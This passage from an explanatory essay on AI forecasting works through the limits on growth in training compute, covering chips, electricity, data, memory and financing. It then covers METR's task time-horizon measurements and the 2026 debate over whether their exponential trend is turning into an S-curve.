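where n is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and t is its length in seconds. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from 2024, Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If Meta's chips achieved 40% of that, the run took

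16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.2 million ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

which agrees with the study's figure for the model.

Epoch AI estimated how fast three of these factors have grown since 2018. The doubling times in the table follow from its rates.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 16 months | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 20 months | 33% |
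| Faster chips | 1.41× | 24 months | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because developers did not disclose every factor for every model. The remaining factor, u, rose by about 10% a year in the 22 models with data. It cannot exceed 100%, so from 40% it can double little more than once.

Chips get faster partly because they hold more transistors, though transistor density now grows slowly, and partly because they calculate using numbers with fewer bits. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But going from 16 bits to one takes only four halvings, and each makes the numbers less precise. The gains from using fewer bits will run out, much as the wasted space on Moore's early chips did.

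Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to the dashboard. The number of chips can keep growing only if someone keeps paying for more.

### Why very long runs don't pay

A developer who wants to release a model on a certain date can start early with today's chips, or wait and train for a shorter time with better chips and better methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve at the exponential rate g. A run of length T has to start T before the release date, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gT) than the technology available at the end. What the run achieves is therefore proportional to

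Te^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g.

Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms make compute three times as effective and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance. The combined growth rate is g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, so the best length for a training run is 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the two rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A developer could train a model for longer than nine months, even for two years. But a rival with the same budget for chips could start 15 months later, finish on the same day, and get the equivalent of about twice as much compute.

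Since 2020, the length of training runs for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. On that trend, runs will reach the limit in May 2027, although the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, for example by spreading one run over several data centres.

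Faster progress lowers this limit. The formula would give a best length of 5.7 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, and 12 months if they improved only twofold.

### A run's share of the world's chips

In October 2026, Juniewicz and You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT set off the boom.

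The computing power used in the largest AI training run grows fivefold a year, while the total supply grows 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. If that share starts at 1%, it would rise to 2%, 4%, 8% and so on, and a single run would need the entire supply after about 6.6 years (log₂100). From then on, training compute could grow no faster than the supply.

While runs are still getting longer, the illustration slightly overstates how fast one run's share of the chip supply grows, because a longer run uses the same chips for more months. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the fivefold growth, the number of chips (adjusted for speed) grows 3.6-fold a year and the share only 1.43-fold. The table gives the years until one run needs the whole supply in each case.

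| Share at the start | Runs keep getting longer | Runs stop getting longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 10 |
| 1% | 13 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 8 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 3.3 |

If Epoch AI is right about the nine-month limit, the last column will soon be the relevant one.

The largest training run probably uses a few percent of the world's AI computing power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, and a training run that used all of Colossus 2 would use 3% of that total.

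A single training run can never use all AI chips, because developers also need chips to serve users and test ideas. Epoch AI found that AI's demand for power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). Its 2024 study estimated that one run could get at most about a quarter of all AI chips. A share of 3% that doubles every year reaches a quarter in about three years.

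### The labs' share and AI's share of the economy

The same arithmetic applies to the companies that train the largest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates for the end of 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. The total was probably still below half with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to other kinds of AI, and to the systems that choose what people see on social media.

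OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the two leading labs start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and keep outgrowing the total at that rate, their share will grow by a third each year. It would reach 40% in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

They may get there sooner. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest cloud companies were increasing their investment by only about 70% a year. Some of the labs' spending pays for higher rents rather than more chips, but the labs are clearly taking compute from other users as well as paying for new supply.

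Once the labs use most of the industry's computing power, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, so for the labs' compute to keep quadrupling annually, the industry's spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year. AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of what the world produces and 3% of American national income.

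The next table shows how soon AI investment would reach larger shares of world output if it starts at 1% and the world economy grows by 3% a year.

| Growth in AI investment | Years to reach 5% | Years to reach 25% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year (recent rate) | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 2.7-fold a year (labs keep quadrupling) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Total investment, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of world output. AI investment could not reach 25% of output without displacing nearly all other investment, so its growth has to slow well before then. Moore reasoned the same way when he saw that his industry's projected revenue would exceed world GDP.

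AI could weaken this limit by making the economy grow faster. Epoch AI pointed out in a 2024 study that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors could sensibly spend trillions on AI systems able to do much of that work. If the economy doubled every few years, AI investment could grow quickly for longer without taking up a larger share of it. But such growth is a forecast far outside recent experience, and anyone who extends the compute trend into the 2030s is relying on it.

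### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study expected electricity to limit training runs first. It worked out what a run in 2030 would need if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the rate it then observed. Such a run would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1, which drew 27 megawatts. The study expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed is then

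27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The study estimated that a single site could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, and that a training run spread across the United States could have 2 to 45 GW. In a later paper, the group again expected power to be the main constraint, ahead of chips and money. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the paper projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power.

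So far companies have found the power. The largest data centres are approaching 1 GW, and AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. The 2024 study estimated that the best-supplied American company could get about 10 GW by 2030. If OpenAI meets its forecast, it will have that much three years earlier.

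Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips that use it. The study put the price of an H100 chip at about $30,000. Building enough gas power to run it and buying the fuel for a training run would add at most $6,000, or 20%. That proportion should rise to about 40% by 2030, because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use, but developers could still afford the electricity.

In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, and a new power station may wait five years for a connection to the grid. But gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and companies can put them next to a data centre. According to the study, suppliers could add 100 GW if they had three to five years' notice. At least up to that scale, the need for electricity delays growth in computing power more than it limits it.

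### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million for such a run to be possible. In 2024 that looked like a vast expansion, but at the recent pace of growth, the world's total would pass 100 million during 2027.

The study forecast that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100%, and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these rates imply that the computing power produced each year would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. It actually grew 2.5-fold, which is in the upper half of that range, so the forecast was good.

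Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, although technical progress normally makes computing cheaper. But production can still jump, as it did when Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

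AI chips could multiply so quickly partly because they began as a small part of the chip industry. In 2024 Nvidia's leading AI chips needed only about 5% of the capacity of one advanced TSMC process. The study projected that the industry's total output of advanced silicon would grow by 5% to 20% a year. If AI used 10% of that output today and its demand grew by 65% a year while total output grew by 20%, AI would need all of it in about seven years, leaving none for phones and ordinary computers.

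Shortages of specific components and equipment limit growth sooner. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor, and factories need special equipment to package the two together. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they could make until 2026. They expected to produce two or three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory, but this source of growth ends once all those lines have been converted. Forecasts of longer-term growth, which did not assume another such jump, were only 45% to 60% a year.

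### Data and delay

A larger model also needs more data. A common approximation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Developers get the most from their compute by increasing N and D together, so each grows only as the square root of C. When compute quadruples, the data has to double. In 2024 the largest known datasets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the web pages that search engines index held about 500 trillion. Compute growing fourfold a year would therefore use up the web's text in about five years.

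Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, thought this would happen sooner. Many newer models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but they train best on three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as models that use all their parameters. He calculated that a typical large training run would ideally use 400 trillion tokens in 2026 and about 1,400 trillion in 2028.

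Unlike the lichen the reindeer ate, text is not used up when a model trains on it. Repeating the same text up to five times works almost as well as using new text, and up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat. Commenters on the essay doubted that results from small datasets would hold for enormous ones, which may already contain explanations of the same facts many times.

Developers can also find or generate more data. Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, and models can write their own training material where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. To train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute for generating games as for learning from them. For language models, the 2024 study speculatively estimated that generating the data would double the compute a training run needs.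 If that is right, running out of human text would set developers back by about five months, the time training compute has recently taken to double.

The study called data the most uncertain of its limits. Its estimates of the largest training run the data would allow ranged from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of more than 3,000.

Delay sets a more physical limit. A model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts on the next, and signals take time to travel between chips. With the chips and networks of 2024, these delays would cap a nine-month training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. That is 15 to 500 times the run projected for 2030, but compute growing fivefold a year would reach it two to four years later. Engineers might raise the cap with better networks or larger batches.

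### Borrowed money

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for AI from their profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If the hyperscalers' borrowing doubled again in each of the next two years while other companies' borrowing stayed the same, that share would rise to about 15% and then 26%. The Bank also estimates that the hyperscalers owe more than $4 trillion, including debts and commitments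 that don't appear on their balance sheets.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank worries that problems in one part of the financial system could spread more easily to others. It also thinks AI borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, including the rates AI companies pay.

Funding can also disappear much faster than power stations or chip factories. Investors lend because they expect AI to earn large profits later. If they change their minds, spending could fall within months, even if every data centre still had electricity. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered.

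### Which limit comes first?

Epoch AI's 2024 and 2025 studies ranked electricity as the first limit on the growth of training compute and chips as the second. Nesov ranked money first. A commenter on his essay expected a shortage of chip factories around 2028, even if investors remained willing to pay.

Rising rents show that computing capacity was scarcer than money in the first half of 2026. They don't show whether chips or electricity limited that capacity, since a data centre needs both. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install its chips in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. This is slight evidence against electricity as the main limit, because if it had been, chips should have waited longer.

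After 2027, the argument that money is the main limit seems stronger. Suppliers can add power stations and factories if customers commit to paying for them, so the limits on power and manufacturing depend partly on finance. The sums involved were small compared with the economy when Epoch AI wrote its first study, but they no longer are. That study left open whether investors would be willing to pay. Epoch AI's newsletter of May 2026 concluded that compute cannot keep growing at this pace unless AI transforms the economy soon.

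### Slowdown or continuation

Nesov based his forecast on the cost of the computers that developers use for their largest training runs. Such a system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same rate of increase, the price would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become a huge commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. He estimated that training systems would become 2,000 times as powerful from 2022 to 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

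One commenter thought this too pessimistic and suggested growth of 1.56 times a year, from 1.3 times as much silicon and 1.2 times as much performance from each piece. In a slowdown, chip designers such as Nvidia would probably have to accept lower profits, and computing would become cheaper. Nesov replied that even eliminating their profit margins would save only about three of the 22 years.

Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study that fourfold growth could continue until 2030. In its later report, *AI in 2030*, it expected exponential growth to continue in investment, data, hardware and energy too, and named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The table compares the largest training run, in FLOP, under each view. Epoch AI made no forecast beyond 2030, so the last two rows of its column only extend the trend.

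| Year | Fourfold growth from 2024 | Nesov: 1.4-fold after 2028 | Commenter: 1.56-fold after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2032 | 3 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 2034 | 5 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |

The forecasts differ by only a factor of two in 2030. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that year would confirm Epoch AI's forecast without refuting Nesov's, because he expected runs to be above the trend before the slowdown. In 2032 the forecasts differ by a factor of about 17.

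Events up to 2026 fit both. Nesov expected a system equal to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and Colossus 2 is somewhat larger. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that investors might be convinced if a new model earned more than $20 billion within a year of its release. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This growth makes it more likely that someone will pay for the systems of 2028, and is the best evidence so far against a slowdown soon afterwards. But revenue would have to keep growing at an extraordinary rate to pay for the $770 billion systems of 2030.

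Spending and rents together would show more than the size of the largest training run, which developers often keep secret. If chip sales slow while rents keep rising, a lack of factories or power stations is limiting supply, and growth should recover as suppliers build more. If rents fall instead, customers no longer want more computing at the current price, and the slowdown Nesov predicts has probably begun. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year after 2028, paid for from AI revenue instead of new debt, that would be strong evidence against his prediction.

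A few slow quarters would be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. Epoch AI already sees hints that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A similar lull ended in mid-2024. Chip performance per dollar had hardly improved until then, but it roughly doubled as a new generation took over.

A slowdown would be visible earlier in data centre construction, because a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site in January 2028 will have the computing power of about 6 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by then. The record will fall behind its trend unless another company is already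 building a much larger site or can expand an existing one quickly.

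## The length of tasks AI can complete and the 2026 dispute over its curve

Computing operations are easy to count, but there is no equally natural unit for AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring it by how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. METR's chart shows that this length has grown exponentially since 2019, and it became the best-known evidence about the pace of AI progress. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether that growth was about to end.

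### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes to do the task. METR hired professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model attempts every task six times.

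Models succeed less often on longer tasks. If t is the human time for a task, METR estimates the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. This formula also produces an S-curve, but the curve describes one model on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time.

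A model's four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, that a computer can grade them, and that the people whose times set the task lengths had no more background than a new employee would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

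METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. But the model's chance of success varied among tasks of roughly that length. It solved about a third of them on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Faster doubling since 2023

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table compares the original and revised doubling times, and its last column shows the revised ones as yearly growth.

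| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the acceleration came from the new tasks. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. But doubling times also get shorter on the original tasks.

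The trend is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. That would shift the whole curve up or down by 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023, without changing how fast it doubles. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

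Equal proportional increases in human time may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for models, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through most of the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth measured in those years may be an artefact. This can't explain the growth that followed, because each doubling beyond 30 minutes should be equally hard. Horizons rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

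### Running out of long tasks

As models improved, METR had fewer and fewer tasks that they could not do. The next table shows how this affected its estimates.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
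| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take it literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long they take people. In January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

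In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

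The update also included work that a computer can't grade, and models did worse on it. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. The November figure of a working week therefore applies to work with checkable answers.

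Longer horizons take more time and money to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every four months, in two years they will be 64 times as long, and the same exercise with tasks 64 times as long would take about a hundred people a full working year. METR may therefore become unable to measure the growth before it ends. If the curve then flattened, readers could not tell from the chart alone whether AI had stopped improving or the test tasks had stopped getting longer.

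### A turning point in June 2025

On 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication, whereas METR had said that any inflection point was far in the future.

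The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes on the task set used for the curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the curve's ceiling must be around 200 minutes. On this curve, AI systems would never be able to complete tasks that take humans much more than three hours.

Ge and his colleagues did not rest their case on this curve, since they accepted that the data alone could not rule out either view. They proposed a reason for the shape. In their account, bigger models and more data improved the base models until the cost of scaling became prohibitive. Just then, developers began training models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Rapid gains from this new technique kept overall growth going, but the technique would reach its limits too. They wrote the time horizon as a product:

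h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time, and reasoning is zero for models that don't use it. They multiplied the two because reasoning makes a model much better, but only if the underlying model is good. When they fitted the formula to METR's data, base ability had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

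### Why a product of S-curves can look exponential

The researchers also proved a theorem about such products. Suppose that k technologies each follow the sigmoid σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), with inflection points spaced α apart, and that overall capability is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Each sigmoid is close to an exponential well before its inflection point and close to 1 well after it, when it barely changes the product. So at first f is approximately a product of k exponentials, whose exponents add up, and it grows like e^(kx). Each time a technology passes its inflection point, its sigmoid levels off and the growth rate of f falls by 1. The table shows this for four technologies.

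| Technologies still growing | Growth rate of the product | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The theorem makes this precise. Before the first inflection point, f stays within a factor of five of a true exponential. Between the first and the last it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after the last it stays between ¼ and 1. Someone with a few noisy measurements could take any stage before the last for steady exponential growth, even though most of the technologies behind it had already levelled off.

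The growth rate does fall along the way, however, so doubling times should get longer with each technology that runs out. METR's data show them getting shorter. The theorem therefore doesn't match the observed trend, but this doesn't refute the fitted model, in which reasoning can grow faster than base ability did. Growth can stay exponential or speed up only if developers introduce new techniques at least as fast as the old ones run out. The paper doesn't judge whether they will, but its model predicts a plateau if they don't.

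### Minutes and logarithms

METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, while the Pennsylvania researchers fitted their single sigmoid to the horizons themselves. This choice largely determines which curve fits better. A forecast of twice the actual horizon is off by 5 minutes for a model with a 5-minute horizon and by 170 minutes for a model with a 170-minute horizon, so the second squared error is more than a thousand times as large. A fit to raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. The two errors are equal in logarithms, so a logarithmic fit also has to match the earlier models, back to 2019.

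The sigmoid has to be very steep to pass near horizons of 56 minutes in February 2025 and 173 minutes in November 2025 with a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds, while METR had measured about five minutes. The sigmoid's figure is too low by a factor of about 80, although the absolute error is only about five minutes.

The paper ranked five curves by their mean squared error in raw time.

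| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The researchers fitted only one of the five curves, the single sigmoid, by minimising this error, so it was almost bound to rank first. They fitted the three base-and-reasoning models to success rates on the tasks. They conceded that the comparison "is not fair", that their product model has more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

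METR rejects a logistic curve because its data show no sign of a slowdown, which leaves the ceiling almost undetermined.

### What later models showed

The single sigmoid failed almost at once. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, above the curve's ceiling of about 200, though the paper's data did not include that model and the estimate's confidence interval extended down to 110. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, with a horizon of about 720 minutes and a confidence interval starting at 318. METR's revised tasks explain some of the gap, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as the revision raised GPT-5's horizon, would still leave it just below 318.

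The product model matched METR's line until July, so testing it required later data. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach about six and a half hours by July. If base ability had little left to gain, reasoning could at most double the horizon after reasoning's inflection point in June, which implies a ceiling of roughly 12 hours. By November, models were completing week-long tasks, or about 40 hours of work. The new task set makes the comparison inexact, but 40 hours would exceed the ceiling even if METR's horizons were 2.3 times too high. METR's seven-month line was also too low.

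Cotra's forecast had the same problem. In January 2026 she extended the long-run trend to a task length of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her estimate to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Seven weeks later she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

### Who owes an explanation?

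Scott Alexander responded to the paper in May 2026 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He ranked it first among mistaken predictions that a curve was about to flatten, ahead of the official forecasts for solar power. The single sigmoid was easy to mock by then, but Alexander did not discuss the product model, whose test was still two months away.

Alexander's main argument does not depend on that paper. He wrote that anyone who says AI will stop short of some worrying level either has a model of what drives progress or treats AI as a black box. Someone with a model should have calculated how fast data centres and algorithms are improving, and should be able to say where earlier forecasters went wrong. Someone without a model needs a default assumption, and Alexander's was Lindy's law, that a trend will last about as long again as it has already lasted.

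The Pennsylvania researchers had named a mechanism, the exhaustion of reasoning, but they had no evidence from outside the curve that reasoning would run out in 2026 rather than 2030. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on LessWrong, comes closer to what Alexander asked for. It predicted that horizons would stop growing tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results, used a sizable share of developers' compute. Until then, developers can increase reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. Someone who knew the share could estimate when this would end. METR still reported tenfold annual growth in November 2026, but the essay's forecast allows for the slowdown to come as late as the end of 2027.

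### Will a trend last as long again?

Alexander's default follows from assuming that an observer arrives at a random moment in a trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted a years, and let u be the fraction of its whole life that has passed. If every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the whole life is a/u. The trend will last more than t further years if a/u is greater than a + t, that is, if u is less than a/(a + t). The chance of this is

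P(more than t further years) = a / (a + t)

which is 50% when t equals a. Alexander dated the present era of AI to 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend lasts more than another two years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, the figure he gave. He had to assume what statisticians call a Pareto distribution to get it, and admitted that he did not know what that meant for AI.

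The seven-year median is very uncertain. By the same formula, the middle 95% of possibilities run from nine more weeks to 273 more years.

One objection is that the rule assumes a lifetime of one to two years is as likely in advance as one of 10 to 20 years or 100 to 200. This is reasonable when the timescale is completely unknown, as with the unfamiliar geyser in Alexander's example, but it would be absurd for people, since a woman of 90 does not have an even chance of reaching 180. The next table shows the results of other assumptions for a trend that has lasted seven years.

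| Assumption about how long such trends last | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|
| No typical length (Alexander's rule) | 22% |
| Long trends rarer (Pareto distribution with exponent 2) | 40% |
| Same risk of ending every year, average life seven years | 25% |
| Every length up to ten years equally likely | 67% |

The starting date matters just as much. Counted from 2017, a date Alexander also mentioned, the trend has an 18% chance of ending within two years. According to the paper he was answering, one kind of growth had already ended and another had begun with o1-preview. By May 2026 that second trend was 20 months old, and his rule gives it a 55% chance of ending within two years. The rule can't settle whether there has been one trend or two, which is what the two sides disagree about.

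The objection therefore succeeds against the 22% figure, but it does less to weaken Alexander's point that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has no reason to put the turning point at the present. A forecaster who does know something about the process can improve on his rule. In 2003, the rules for shrinking transistors while keeping chips cool were 29 years old, and Alexander's rule would have given them a 12% chance of failing by 2007. They did fail by then, and an engineer who had seen how fast leakage was rising could have given a much higher figure. The expected limits on funding for AI compute similarly justify a figure above 22% for the growth that depends on that funding.

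### The same progress on three scales

Whether growth is exponential also depends on what people measure. Toby Ord uses chess ratings as an example. The difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores against each other, and a player 400 points ahead can expect ten points for every one the opponent scores. Suppose a chess program starts 800 points below a champion whose strength never changes and gains 100 points a year.

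| Year | Rating compared with champion | Points scored per champion's point | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The three columns describe the same program. Its rating rises in a straight line, the number of points it scores for each point the champion scores grows exponentially, and its share of the points follows an S-curve. Someone who saw only the share column might conclude in year 12 that progress was ending, even though the rating was still rising at the same rate.

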